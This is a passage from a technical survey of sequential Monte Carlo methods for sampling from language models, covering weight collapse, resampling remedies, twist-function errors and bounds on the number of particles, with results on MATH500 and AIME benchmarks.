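Language models are prone to both failures partly because texts are long and each token adds to the variance of the log-weights. Sharp rewards make both failures worse. When the potential is exp(β r), doubling β quadruples the variance of the log-weights, which reduces an ESS of 37% of N to about 2%.

The weights can collapse even without an external reward. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses SMC for power sampling, which draws texts in proportion to p(x)^α with α above 1. The potential is therefore φ(x) = p(x)^(α−1). Power sampling favours texts to which the base model already assigns high probability, in the hope that these are more often correct.

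Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each text starting with A then has probability 0.06, and the text starting with B has probability 0.4. With α = 2, the squared probabilities add up to 0.036 for A and 0.16 for B, so the power distribution gives B 82%. A temperature of 1/2 squares and renormalises the first token's probabilities without accounting for the endings, so B gets only 31%.

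Azizi and colleagues use this low-temperature distribution as the proposal and correct it with weights. They prove that sampling at temperature 1/α is the best single-step proposal among those that use only the tokens so far. The incremental weight is the sum of p(v | text so far)^α over all possible next tokens v, so, as with the twist-induced proposal, it does not depend on the token drawn. In the example, the incremental weight is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so particles that start with A lose nine tenths of their weight.

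This sum is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and much smaller when the probability is spread over many. Its logarithm is −(α − 1) times the Rényi entropy, which measures that spread. If this entropy averages 0.02 higher along one text than along another, then at α = 4 their weights differ after 200 tokens by a factor of exp(3 × 0.02 × 200), or about 160,000. The best single-step proposal therefore does not prevent collapse over a long text.

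Scores from a reward model can separate the particles too early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model to score the first 1,000 tokens of solutions to 128 competition problems. The scores were consistently higher than the estimated rate at which such beginnings led to a correct answer. A uniform overestimate would do no harm, because the weights use exp(r) and the common factor cancels, but the scores also differed widely between particles when the text still gave little indication of the outcome. Resampling then turned these early differences into a permanent choice of opening.

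### What the remedies change

Some remedies slow the collapse of the weights, and others reduce the damage that resampling does to ancestry.

| Remedy | What it does | Extra computation | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling only at low ESS | Resamples less often | None | Kept |
| Systematic resampling | Makes the number of copies less random | None | Kept |
| Exponent ramp | Sharpens the target gradually | None | Kept |
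| Entropic particle filtering | Flattens early weights | None, or one extra step per particle with look-ahead | Changed |
| Metropolis–Hastings rejuvenation | Rewrites duplicated particles | New text, and often trial continuations | Kept in the standard form |
| Chopthin | Resamples without making the weights equal | None | Kept |
| Chopthin with a weight floor | Also raises very low weights | None | Changed |

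With enough particles, a remedy that keeps the target still leads to σ, while one that changes the target leads to a different distribution.

### Resampling less often and sharpening gradually

Azizi and colleagues tested several resampling thresholds on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64 particles and α = 4. Their sampler checked the ESS every 64 tokens.

| Resample when ESS is below | Accuracy (%) | Resampling steps per problem | Distinct parents per step |
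|---|---|---|---|
| Never resample | 72.6 | 0 | – |
| 16 | 74.6 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 32 | 76.2 | 7.0 | 13 |
| 48 | 75.6 | 12.0 | 18 |
| Always resample | 75.2 | 19.5 | 22 |

Compared with the best threshold, never resampling lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and resampling at every check lowered it by one point, which suggests that weight collapse was the more serious failure here. Azizi and colleagues attribute the one-point loss to discarding unusual lines of reasoning too soon, but it amounts to only five problems out of 500.

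All these runs used systematic resampling. The method lays the particles' shares of the weight end to end along a line of length 1, then places N evenly spaced marks on the line, starting from a random offset. Each particle gets one copy for every mark in its share. A particle with share w therefore gets Nw copies, rounded up or down, and if the weights are equal, each particle gets exactly one copy. But a particle with less than the average weight disappears with probability 1 − Nw. In Ahmadi and colleagues' experiments with LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, switching from multinomial to systematic resampling raised the number of surviving founders from 5.2 to 6.2 out of 16, but the percentage of problems with at least one correct particle stayed at 90.8%.

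Azizi and colleagues address early weight collapse with an exponent ramp. Their intermediate targets are p(x₁…xₜ)^αₜ, where αₜ rises in equal steps from 1 to α over the first tokens and then stays at α. The intermediate targets cancel, as in any SMC sampler, so the final target remains p(x)^α. The ramp only postpones part of the weighting until the particles have had time to diverge.

Without a ramp, the ESS after 64 tokens was 14.5 out of 64, and accuracy was 74.0%. A ramp over 100 tokens raised the ESS to 27.5 and accuracy to 76.2%. A ramp over 400 tokens raised the ESS to 48.0, but accuracy fell to 75.4%. Raising the ESS therefore does not always improve accuracy. When the weights are nearly equal, the sampler has little basis for directing computation towards better texts.

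With these settings, Power-SMC solved 71.5% of the MATH500 problems using Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 62.8% for low temperature alone and 67.0% for picking the most probable of 64 complete texts. It took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation. An earlier method for the same target, which repeatedly rewrites a single text, scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long.

### Flattening the early weights

Entropic particle filtering, the method of Giannone and colleagues, flattens the weights when the ESS is low. It replaces exp(r) with exp(r/τ), where the temperature is

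τ = (N / ESS) × (1 − fraction of the maximum number of steps already used).

The method applies this only in the first half of the steps and only when the ESS is at most N/2, so τ is never below 1. For example, with 16 particles, an ESS of 2 and a quarter of the steps used, τ is 6. A particle that would otherwise be 20 times as likely as another to become a parent is then only 1.65 times as likely.

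An optional look-ahead generates one more reasoning step for each particle, scores it, multiplies the particle's weight by that score, and discards the step. The score roughly estimates how well the text can continue, which is what a twist is meant to estimate.

Flattening the weights would preserve the target if each copy then carried a weight equal to its original weight divided by its flattened weight. Entropic particle filtering instead computes new weights from the current scores at every step, so early scores count for less in its target than they do in plain particle filtering. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* weights particles by the model's own uncertainty, which has no fixed upper bound. To limit collapse, it subtracts the mean across all particles and divides by the standard deviation before exponentiating. This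 also changes the target, because a text's weight then depends on the other texts in the run.

Giannone and colleagues tested entropic particle filtering on two years of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over runs with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. The same reward model guided generation and chose the final answer.

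| Model | Year | Plain particle filtering | Entropic | Entropic with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2024 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2024 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

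Entropic filtering beat plain filtering in six of the eight comparisons, and adding look-ahead improved entropic filtering in all four cases tested. Each figure averages five runs, but several of the differences are small, and each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The gains seem to be larger for long texts. With Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 problems, entropic filtering scored 38.9% against 26.6% when solutions were limited to 12,000 tokens, but 18.9% against 20.0% when they were limited to 4,000. This is consistent with weight collapse getting worse with length. The effect of the number of particles, N, is less clear. Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage is greatest with few particles, but their weighted averages mostly show the opposite. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2024 problems, the scores are 17.1% against 11.2% when the average gives more weight to large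 N, and 5.6% against 7.0% when it gives more weight to small N.

### Rewriting duplicated particles

After resampling, several particles may be identical. A rejuvenation move tries to replace a duplicate x with a changed version x′. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method in statistics, accepts the change with probability

min(1, γ(x′) Q(x | x′) / (γ(x) Q(x′ | x))),

where γ is the current intermediate target and Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when starting from x. If x′ is twice as likely as x under γ, and proposals are equally likely in both directions, the move from x to x′ always succeeds and the reverse move succeeds half the time. The two-to-one ratio between them stays as it was, so the move keeps the target.

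*Sampling for Quality* uses such moves in a sampler with 16 particles, but its weights and acceptance rule have different targets. The weights target a low-temperature version of the model combined with the reward, while the acceptance rule targets the power distribution combined with the reward. The sampler also applies the moves only to duplicates with low rewards, so a particle can move from a low reward to a high one but not back.

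With the same reward and number of particles, this sampler solved 60.4% of the MATH500 problems using DeepSeek-Math-7B, compared with 51.6% for ordinary SMC. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 78.2% and 75.6%. The sampler adds both look-ahead and rejuvenation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The gains on programming problems were larger, between 9 and 15 points, but there the reward included unit test results, and passing unit tests was also the measure of success.

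The moves need a lot of extra generation. Each attempt writes a new block of text, then two trial continuations of the old version and two of the new one. An attempt rewrites only the latest block, which is 512 tokens long in the mathematics experiments. It makes the particles differ again from that block onwards, but it can't restore an opening that the sampler has lost.

### Keeping unequal weights

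Ordinary resampling makes all the weights equal, which is more than it needs to do. Chopthin, a scheme that Gandy and Lau published in 2016, only limits how unequal they can be. It computes a threshold a from the current weights and treats each particle as follows:

- If its weight w is below a, it survives with probability w/a, and its weight rises to a.
- If its weight is between a and ηa/2, it stays as it is.
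- If its weight is higher, the sampler splits it into copies that share the weight equally.

Chopthin sets the threshold a so that the expected total number of copies is N. A light particle's expected weight stays at (w/a) × a = w, so chopthin preserves the target distribution. The user chooses η, the maximum ratio of the largest weight to the smallest after resampling. This limit guarantees an ESS of at least 4ηN/(η + 1)², which is N/2 for η = 3 + √8, or about 5.8.

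Consider four particles with 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the weight. With this η, the threshold is about 0.13, and the probabilities that each particle leaves at least one descendant are:

| Share of the weight | Multinomial | Systematic | Chopthin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| 15% | 48% | 60% | 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 20% | 39% |

In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared chopthin with systematic resampling on three ordinary left-to-right models and five benchmarks, using 32 particles. With chopthin, the final particles included a correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 settings.

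This did not improve accuracy when the returned text was drawn in proportion to weight. Chopthin scored higher in seven settings, lower in six and the same in two. Similar results would be expected from two schemes with the same target, because the sampler seldom returns a correct text that survives with a low weight. Ahmadi and colleagues obtained most of their accuracy gains, which reached 10.6 points, by taking a vote across the distinct final texts, which gives a best guess at the answer rather than a sample from the target.

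Chopthin also does little for particles whose weights are already close to zero. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi and colleagues therefore raise any weight below 1/N of the largest to that floor before resampling. They tested this on diffusion models with 16 particles, using the model's confidence in its own tokens as the potential. Coverage in the table is the percentage of problems with at least one correct particle. Each cell lists results for multinomial resampling, chopthin, and chopthin with the floor, in that order.

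| Model and benchmark | Surviving founders (out of 16) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 / 7.5 / 10.0 | 90.8 / 92.9 / 94.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH500 | 2.7 / 3.9 / 7.0 | 54.2 / 57.2 / 63.6 |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.06 / 1.10 / 4.4 | 78.5 / 77.3 / 89.9 |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 1.3 / 1.6 / 4.7 | 49.4 / 52.4 / 75.0 |

For Dream-7B, whose particles nearly always came from one founder, chopthin alone changed little and the floor had most of the effect. The effect on accuracy depended on how the sampler chose its answer. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.7% when a separate reward model chose the answer, but fell from 77.6% to 70.6% when the sampler chose the text with the highest confidence. The floor keeps texts that the original target gives little weight, so it helps only if something other than that weight identifies the good ones.

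The floor changes the target, because the raised weights carry over to later steps. With 16 particles, it can in theory shift up to 48% of the total weight at one step. In the runs with LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, the particles at the floor held an average of 6% of the weight. The experiments used only positive potentials. With a hard constraint, the floor would give positive weight to a partial text that had already broken the constraint, so a sampler would have to exempt weights of zero from it.

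### When one good answer is enough

Loss of ancestry matters less when each request needs only one text, because the sampler discards all the other particles. The main concern is then how it chose the shared opening. If the early weights were accurate and there were enough particles at that point, the opening is close to a fair draw from σ, and another run may choose a different one.

Repeated-sampling results from Azizi and colleagues support this view. They drew up to 16 independent texts per problem on MATH500 and counted a problem as solved if any was correct. Power-SMC reached about 98%, while a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning levelled off near 90%. Only 14 of the 64 particles typically had descendants after a single resampling step in Power-SMC, yet separate runs still found different solutions. Getting this variety requires a full set of particles for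 each text.

A small set of particles may be enough on easy problems, because losing alternatives does little harm when the model strongly favours one correct solution. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, ran Power-SMC with eight particles and used its estimate of Z to measure how uncertain the model was about each MATH500 problem. They then repeated the runs with 64 particles. Over three repetitions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the extra particles changed accuracy by −0.6 points on the third of problems with the least uncertainty, and by +2.4 and +2.6 points on the other two thirds.

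Losing diversity does more harm when the user needs several texts from one run, as in fuzzing, or treats agreement between particles as a sign that an answer is right. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how well such agreement separates correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.72, while the log-probability of the returned text scored between 0.64 and 0.86. They explain that particles with shared ancestors agree too easily, even when the answer is wrong. Merging identical texts before a vote, as in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, removes exact copies, but texts that share an opening and differ later can still contain the same early mistake.

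## Errors in the twist function

A sampler can keep its particles diverse and still go wrong if the twist function misjudges partial texts, because the twist decides which of them the sampler copies. The harm depends on whether the sampler later corrects for the misjudgement. Papers use the word "bias" for three errors that respond very differently to extra particles:

- Finite-particle bias comes from dividing the weights by their random total. It can occur even when the twist is perfect, and it disappears as N grows.
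- Misdirected resampling occurs when the twist is wrong but the final weights are right. The sampler then spends most of its particles on the wrong partial texts. This error also disappears as N grows, but N may have to be very large.
- A wrong target results when the sampler leaves out the final correction or uses step scores that do not cancel. Extra particles then bring the output closer to a distribution other than σ.

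Twisted SMC avoids a wrong target because its twists cancel in the final weights.

### A misleading twist

Suppose a twist network gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.05 in the two-branch example, where the exact values are 0.01 and 0.9. The sampler draws ten first tokens from the base model and resamples. In a typical run, nine particles start with A and have a total weight of 4.5, while the one that starts with B has a weight of 0.05, or 1.1% of the total, so resampling usually drops it. B survives this step in about 11% of all runs, including the 35% that never draw B.

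The final weights counteract this. A finished text that passes gets the weight φ/ψ, which is 1/0.5 = 2 if it starts with A and 1/0.05 = 20 if it starts with B. Since 1% of the A texts and 90% of the B texts pass, the average final weights are 0.02 and 18. With very many particles, 98.9% start with A after resampling and 1.1% start with B. Multiplying these shares by the average weights gives 0.0198 for A and 0.198 for B, a ratio of one to ten. B's share is therefore 10/11, or 91%, which matches its share under the target.

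Ten particles are far too few for this correction to work. About 81% of SMC runs end with no passing text, compared with 35% for best-of-10, which uses no twist. The estimate of Z is zero in these failed SMC runs, roughly 0.1 in another 9%, and typically 0.8 or 0.9 in the remaining 10%. The estimates average 0.099, as the theory guarantees, but almost all the runs with an estimate near that average return a text that starts with A.

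A bad twist can be worse than no twist, even in a sampler that corrects for it. The e^L rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a rough estimate of how many particles are needed. If we treat the misled sampler's particles as draws from a proposal, e^L is about 75, compared with 10 for the base model.

### When the correction is missing

The table shows how the same misleading twist affects three samplers that differ only in their last step. It gives the percentage of returned texts that start with B, which should be 91%. The first two rows leave out runs with no passing text. These make up 81% of runs with ten particles, 14% with 100 and almost none with 1,000.

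| Last step | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each text by φ/ψ | 53 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Discard failures, then pick at random | 51 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Pick at random without checking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first sampler improves with more particles. The third returns whatever texts the twist function favoured, and its steering reduces the share of texts that pass the constraint from the base model's 9.9% to 2%.

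The second sampler is the easiest to mistake for a correct one because its final filter ensures that every text it returns satisfies the constraint. But it applies φ without dividing by ψ, so its target is proportional to p × ψ × φ. This is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0045 for A and 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0045 for B. The filter doesn't correct the proportions that the early scores distorted.

The distortion grows when a sampler multiplies weights by the raw score at every step. Suppose A's score stays at 0.5 and B's at 0.05 for three resampling steps. A correct sampler multiplies by the ratio of the new score to the old one, which is 1 at the second and third steps. Multiplying by the raw score instead favours A by a factor of ten at every step, and B's share after three steps is about 1 in 9,000.

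### Which methods correct for a wrong score

We can classify a method by multiplying all the factors it applies to a finished text, including those in its proposal. If the scores of partial texts cancel and leave p(x)φ(x)/q(x), a wrong score only misdirects resampling. Otherwise, the method targets the wrong distribution.

Twisted SMC passes this test with either the base model or the twist-induced proposal. Loula and colleagues' samplers also pass, as long as their checks never assign zero to a partial program or molecule that could still succeed.

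Guided decoding without weights, the method FUDGE uses, fails here. It draws each token in proportion to p times the score and returns the resulting text. With the misleading twist, 1.1% of its texts start with B. Generating more texts and keeping those that pass raises B's share to 50%, for the reason given above, but no further. The method would be exact if the score were exact, so its accuracy depends entirely on the scorer.

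Greedy or top-K decoding on prefix scores also fails. Beam search guided by a process reward model, for example, keeps only the K partial solutions with the highest scores. Suppose the sampler draws ten first tokens in the two-branch example and keeps the five with the highest scores. With the misleading twist, B survives only if at least six of the ten particles drew it, which happens about once in 7,000 runs. B's survival becomes even less likely if the sampler draws more tokens and keeps the top half. With random resampling, by contrast, B's chance of survival grows with N.

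*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this risk. A process reward model scored the first step of a correct solution lower than the first step of a wrong one, so a search that kept only the higher-scoring step would have lost the correct answer immediately. The paper proposes particle filtering because it gives low-scoring solutions some chance of surviving.

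### Which distribution Rollout Roulette samples

The method is a particle filter that resamples after each reasoning step, using scores from a process reward model. Puri and colleagues describe the task as conditioning on a series of imagined verdicts. The reward model's score r̂ₜ is the probability that a judge accepts the solution after step t, and the target is the model's distribution given that the judge accepts every step. This target is proportional to

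p(x) × r̂₁ × r̂₂ × … × r̂_T,

where T here counts reasoning steps.

The algorithm in their appendix follows a different rule. At each step it chooses parents with a softmax, which makes their probabilities proportional to exp(r̂ₜ), and it never divides by the factor from the step before. With many particles, the solutions it generates therefore approach a distribution proportional to

p(x) × exp(r̂₁ + r̂₂ + …),

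with one term for each round of resampling. (The main text instead describes a running product of the scores but then puts it through a softmax too, so that version does not give the stated target either.)

Suppose two solutions are equally likely under the base model, but one scores 0.9 after each of three steps and the other scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The stated target makes the first solution 4.5 times as likely as the second. The algorithm makes it 2.5 times as likely if it resamples on all three scores. If the weights cancelled, the two would be equally likely, because their last scores are the same. An early mistake by the reward model therefore affects the result permanently, even if its later scores are accurate. The same is true of the stated target, which is designed to reward solutions that look acceptable throughout.

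A finished solution stays in the pool while others continue, and the algorithm includes its score in every later round of resampling. The number of times that score counts therefore depends on how long the other solutions are.

The softmax keeps the weights fairly even if the scores are probabilities, because the factor exp(r̂) then lies between 1 and 2.7, and the effective sample size of a single step cannot fall below 79% of N. Giannone and colleagues, whose entropic method starts from the same softmax rule, found much more severe weight collapse with the same reward model, presumably because their implementation puts the scores on a wider scale. A wider scale would change the strength of the steering, but the factors would still not cancel.

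Puri and colleagues also state a theorem that the weighted particles give an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy under their target. This fails with a single particle. When N = 1, resampling has no effect and the only normalised weight is 1, so the expected accuracy is that of the base model. With unnormalised weights, a correctly weighted sampler gives an unbiased estimate of the target's accuracy multiplied by the unknown Z. Dividing by an estimate of Z brings back finite-particle bias.

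### How well it solves problems

Even so, the method can find correct answers. Puri and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on MATH500, with 32 generations per problem and the same reward model for each method. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) runs several beam searches in parallel.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
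|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 54.4 | 70.0 | 79.6 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Beam search | 76.2 | 83.0 | 86.9 |
| DVTS | 76.6 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Particle filtering | 79.3 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

Particle filtering did best with all three models, though with the largest it beat beam search by only four problems out of 500. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the three models solved 6, 7 and 10 with particle filtering and 5, 4 and 7 with beam search. With Llama-3.1-8B, DVTS needed 128 generations to match what particle filtering achieved with eight.

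These results support the argument that random selection tolerates a flawed scorer better than strict pruning does. They don't show that the method samples accurately, because it scores all finished solutions with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A sampler with the wrong target can still do well on this test if its pool contains a correct answer and the reward model scores that answer highest.

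On 100 of the MATH500 problems, a weaker reward model, EurusPRM-Stage2, gave poor results with few particles but eventually matched the best reward model as the number of particles grew. A simple explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, whatever distribution it comes from. The result resembles misdirected resampling whose effect fades with more particles, but the cancellation argument can't explain it because the early scores never cancel in this algorithm.

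### Where the errors come from

Many twist errors arise because the training data contains few successes. If one text in a thousand satisfies the constraint, a network that predicts failure for every partial text is right 99.9% of the time, so training does little to teach it which openings lead to success.

Estimating the twist from trial completions instead adds noise, which can cause permanent errors under a hard constraint. With four completions per estimate, the estimated twist of A is zero 96% of the time, and the sampler then drops the particle for good. Only about 4% of A's contribution to the target remains, so A's share of the output falls from 9% to 0.4%, however many particles the sampler uses. Adding a small constant to every estimate would solve this, because the final weights could then correct the remaining error.

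With a graded potential such as exp(β r), the estimates are never zero, so noise only makes resampling favor the wrong particles. Kim and colleagues varied the number of completions per estimate when generating proteins with a diffusion model. More completions consistently raised rewards, whether the proposal was the base model or a fine-tuned one, but running time rose in proportion.

Errors also arise when the partial texts used to train the network differ from those it scores during generation. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results of regression, which trains on samples from the base model, to this mismatch. If an opening begins half of the texts drawn from σ but only one in 10,000 of the base model's, it has almost no influence on the average training error. The network's estimate for that opening can therefore be badly wrong while the average error stays low.

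Resampling makes the mismatch worse. Among partial texts with equally good prospects, the sampler copies those that the twist overestimates, so overestimated texts make up a growing share of the surviving particles. Measuring the twist's average error on ordinary text would not reveal this.

A scorer can still be useful outside its training data. Puri and colleagues used their mathematical reward model to guide Llama-3.1-8B on questions about finance and chemistry. On 150 finance questions, particle filtering scored 70.3%, compared with 68.7% for the best alternative, a majority vote, which is a lead of only two or three questions. On 325 mostly chemistry questions, it scored 84.2%, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N. They suggest that the reward model has learned to judge reasoning more generally.

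### Errors that level off

*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) analyses samplers that have both too few particles and a wrong target. It studies diffusion models, which generate continuous data such as images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A transition kernel is the rule that gives the probabilities for one such step. An exact kernel is rarely available, so a practical sampler uses a trained network and a numerical approximation.

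They split the total error into two parts. One is the distance between the particles and the distribution that the implemented sampler would reach with infinitely many particles. The other is the distance between that distribution and the intended target. Their bound has the form

error ≤ C/√N + (starting error + step-size error + network error + potential error),

where C and the terms in brackets do not depend on N. Four times as many particles halve the first term and leave the others unchanged. (A companion question, how large N must be for a given twist error, has theorems of its own for language models, including those of Golowich and colleagues.)

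The potential error compares the factors that the sampler applies at each step with ideal factors that would lead to the intended target. Any sequence of factors whose product gives the right final weight can serve as the ideal. A sampler whose twists cancel therefore has zero potential error, even if the twists are poor. The twist errors that persist are the same under the bound and the cancellation argument.

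Strasman and colleagues tested the bound on a problem whose exact answer they could calculate. The data formed four clusters in a plane, and the samplers had to condition on a noisy measurement of the horizontal coordinate. The measurement ruled out the two clusters on the left but not the two on the right. Each sampler then estimated the probability that a point lay in a rectangle around one of the clusters on the right.

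One experiment compared three kernels. With the exact kernel, the error kept falling at about the rate 1/√N. With a numerical approximation to it, the error fell at first and then levelled off. The error also levelled off with a third kernel, which combined the approximation with a deliberate error in the network's output. The weights used the exact probability of the measurement given each partly denoised point, which is the optimal twist here, so the plateaus came from the kernels alone.

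The numerical part of this problem doesn't arise with language models, because the base model's next-token probabilities define p and the sampler can compute them exactly. A similar plateau appears, however, if the sampler draws from a modified model and omits the correction p/q. Puri and colleagues, for example, generate text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely. Drawing the first token of the two-branch example at this temperature lowers B's probability from 10% to 6%. Even with perfect weights for everything else, B's share of the output then approaches 85% instead of 91%. One can treat the modified model as the new base model, as Puri and colleagues in effect do, but that changes the target.

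In the same experiment, Strasman and colleagues replaced the exact kernel with a faulty one at a single step and found that the error affected the final estimate less when more guided steps followed it. Every step in their model can move a point, so later steps can undo an early displacement. But a language model that writes from left to right never revises its first token, so an early mistake can be permanent.

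## How many particles are enough

When the twists cancel in the final weights, a sampler approaches σ as the number of particles N grows, however poor the twists are. Computation also grows with N, so this guarantee is useful only if a practical number of particles gets the sampler close to σ. Several recent papers prove upper and lower bounds on the number needed for language models.

### The main bound

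Golowich and colleagues analyse SMC with the base model as proposal and resampling at every step. They prove that the total variation distance between its output and σ is at most

√( T² × C_act × (C_χ + 1) / N ),

where T is the number of steps. C_act measures how far the base model is from the target, and C_χ measures how wrong the twist is.

The action-level coverage, C_act, is the largest value of σ(v | text so far) / p(v | text so far) over all tokens v and all partial texts. If the base model p gives a token a probability of 30% and the target σ gives it 60%, the ratio is 2. This ratio is also the factor by which adding the token multiplies the optimal twist ψ*.

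C_act can be small even when the constraint is very rarely met. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, under the constraint that c never appears. For 64 letters, Z is (2/3)⁶⁴, so rejection sampling would need about 190 billion tries. But at each step the target raises the probabilities of a and b from 1/3 to 1/2, so C_act is 1.5.

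C_act can also be large when texts satisfy the constraint fairly often. In the two-branch example, suppose the second token decides whether the text passes. After A, the target raises the probability of a passing token from 1% to 100%, so C_act is 100, even though one text in ten passes. Golowich and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that weights such steps by how often they occur under σ.

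C_χ is the largest chi-square divergence of σₜ from the twisted target πₜ at any step t. At each step this divergence equals

(average of ψ/ψ* under σ) × (average of ψ*/ψ under σ) − 1.

It is 0 for a perfect twist, and 1 if πₜ puts half its probability on partial texts that cannot succeed and otherwise matches σₜ. It is about 74 for the misleading twist in the previous section, which scored A at 0.5 and B at 0.05.

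Now take a text of 64 tokens with C_act = 2 and C_χ = 1, and allow an error of 0.1. An error of this size means that no property is more than 10 percentage points too common or too rare in the output. As Emara and colleagues note, the total variation distance also limits the error in any score that runs from 0 to 1. The required number of particles is

N = 64² × 2 × 2 / 0.1² ≈ 1.6 million.

Golowich and colleagues use 32 particles in most of their experiments. For N = 32, the formula gives a bound of 22.6, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only with more than 16,384 particles.

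### Why the bound is so large

The proof follows the sampler's running estimate of Z, corrected by the weighted average of ψ*/ψ over the particles. This corrected estimate starts at Z and stays there on average. At the last step ψ and ψ* are both equal to φ, so it becomes the sampler's own estimate of Z. Each step shifts it at random, typically by no more than √(C_act (C_χ + 1)/N) as a fraction of Z, and adding up T such shifts gives the factor T. The distance of the output from σ is at most half the average relative error in the final estimate. (The published bound drops this half. Keeping it would reduce the 1.6 million to about 410,000.)

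Random shifts usually cancel in part, which would suggest √T instead of T. The standard way to show this is to add up variances, but these can grow exponentially with T. Golowich and colleagues construct a case with C_act = 2 and chi-square divergences of at most 2 in which the variance of the running estimate reaches about 2^(T/2)/N. They therefore add up the absolute sizes of the shifts, which gives a usable bound but ignores cancellation.

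The bound also has to hold for the worst combination of model, constraint and twist with the given constants, and many combinations need far fewer particles. In the three-letter example with a perfect twist, the bound is about 610,000 particles, but 32 are plenty. A particle survives a step if it does not draw c, regardless of whether it draws a or b, so every surviving text is an exact sample from σ. The sampler fails only if all 32 particles draw c at the same step, and the probability of this over 64 steps is less than one in a trillion.

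A few rare partial texts that the twist scores far too low can make the chi-square divergence huge. Another version of the theorem limits their effect by replacing C_χ + 1 with a number M that the user chooses. For each step, it then adds to the error the probability under σ of the partial texts that πₜ makes at least M times too rare. A twist that nearly excludes a thousandth of the target at one step therefore adds only 0.001 to the error.

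Golowich and colleagues also use the two constants to organise earlier research. Methods that train a better twist lower C_χ, while methods that change the proposal lower C_act, because the ratio is then between the target and the proposal instead of the target and the base model.

### A perfect twist still needs more particles for longer texts

Part of the dependence on sequence length T is unavoidable in the worst case. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a perfect twist and a small C_act, the error of SMC with N particles can be as large as a constant times √T/N. A small error may therefore require on the order of √T particles.

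In one example, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every 1 doubles the potential. Each token is then 1 with probability 2/3 under the target distribution σ. With two particles, both draw 1 a quarter of the time. They differ half of the time, and weighted selection then picks the 1 with probability 2/3. The sampler therefore produces a 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 58%, instead of 67%. This finite-particle bias recurs at every token.

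With N particles, the expected number of 1s is too low by about 0.15/N per token, or 0.15 × T/N over a text of T tokens. The number of 1s naturally varies between texts by about √T/2. The bias becomes noticeable when these two amounts are of similar size, which happens when N is around √T. For 64 tokens, 10 particles give an error of about 0.1 and 32 particles give 0.03. For 10,000 tokens, an error of 0.1 takes about 125 particles. These particle counts are practical and far below the upper bound, which is about 550,000 particles for 64 tokens. Golowich and colleagues leave the true dependence on length open.

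The shortfall arises because the particles compete for shares of a random total weight. Golowich and colleagues remove the competition with a variant that they call SMC with rejection sampling. To fill each of the N places at the next step, it repeats the following until a text is accepted:

1. Pick one of the current partial texts at random, all with equal probability.
2. Extend it by a token from the base model.
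3. Accept the extended text with probability ψ(new text) / (η ψ(old text)), where η is at least as large as the biggest possible ratio of the two twists.

In the example, the twist ratio is 4/3 for a 1 and 2/3 for a 0, so with η = 4/3 the sampler always accepts a 1 and accepts a 0 half the time. An accepted token is therefore 1 with probability 2/3, regardless of the other particles. With a perfect twist, every partial text also has the same overall chance of acceptance, so one particle is enough for exact sampling. The sampler draws from the twist-induced proposal without computing a twist for every token in the vocabulary.

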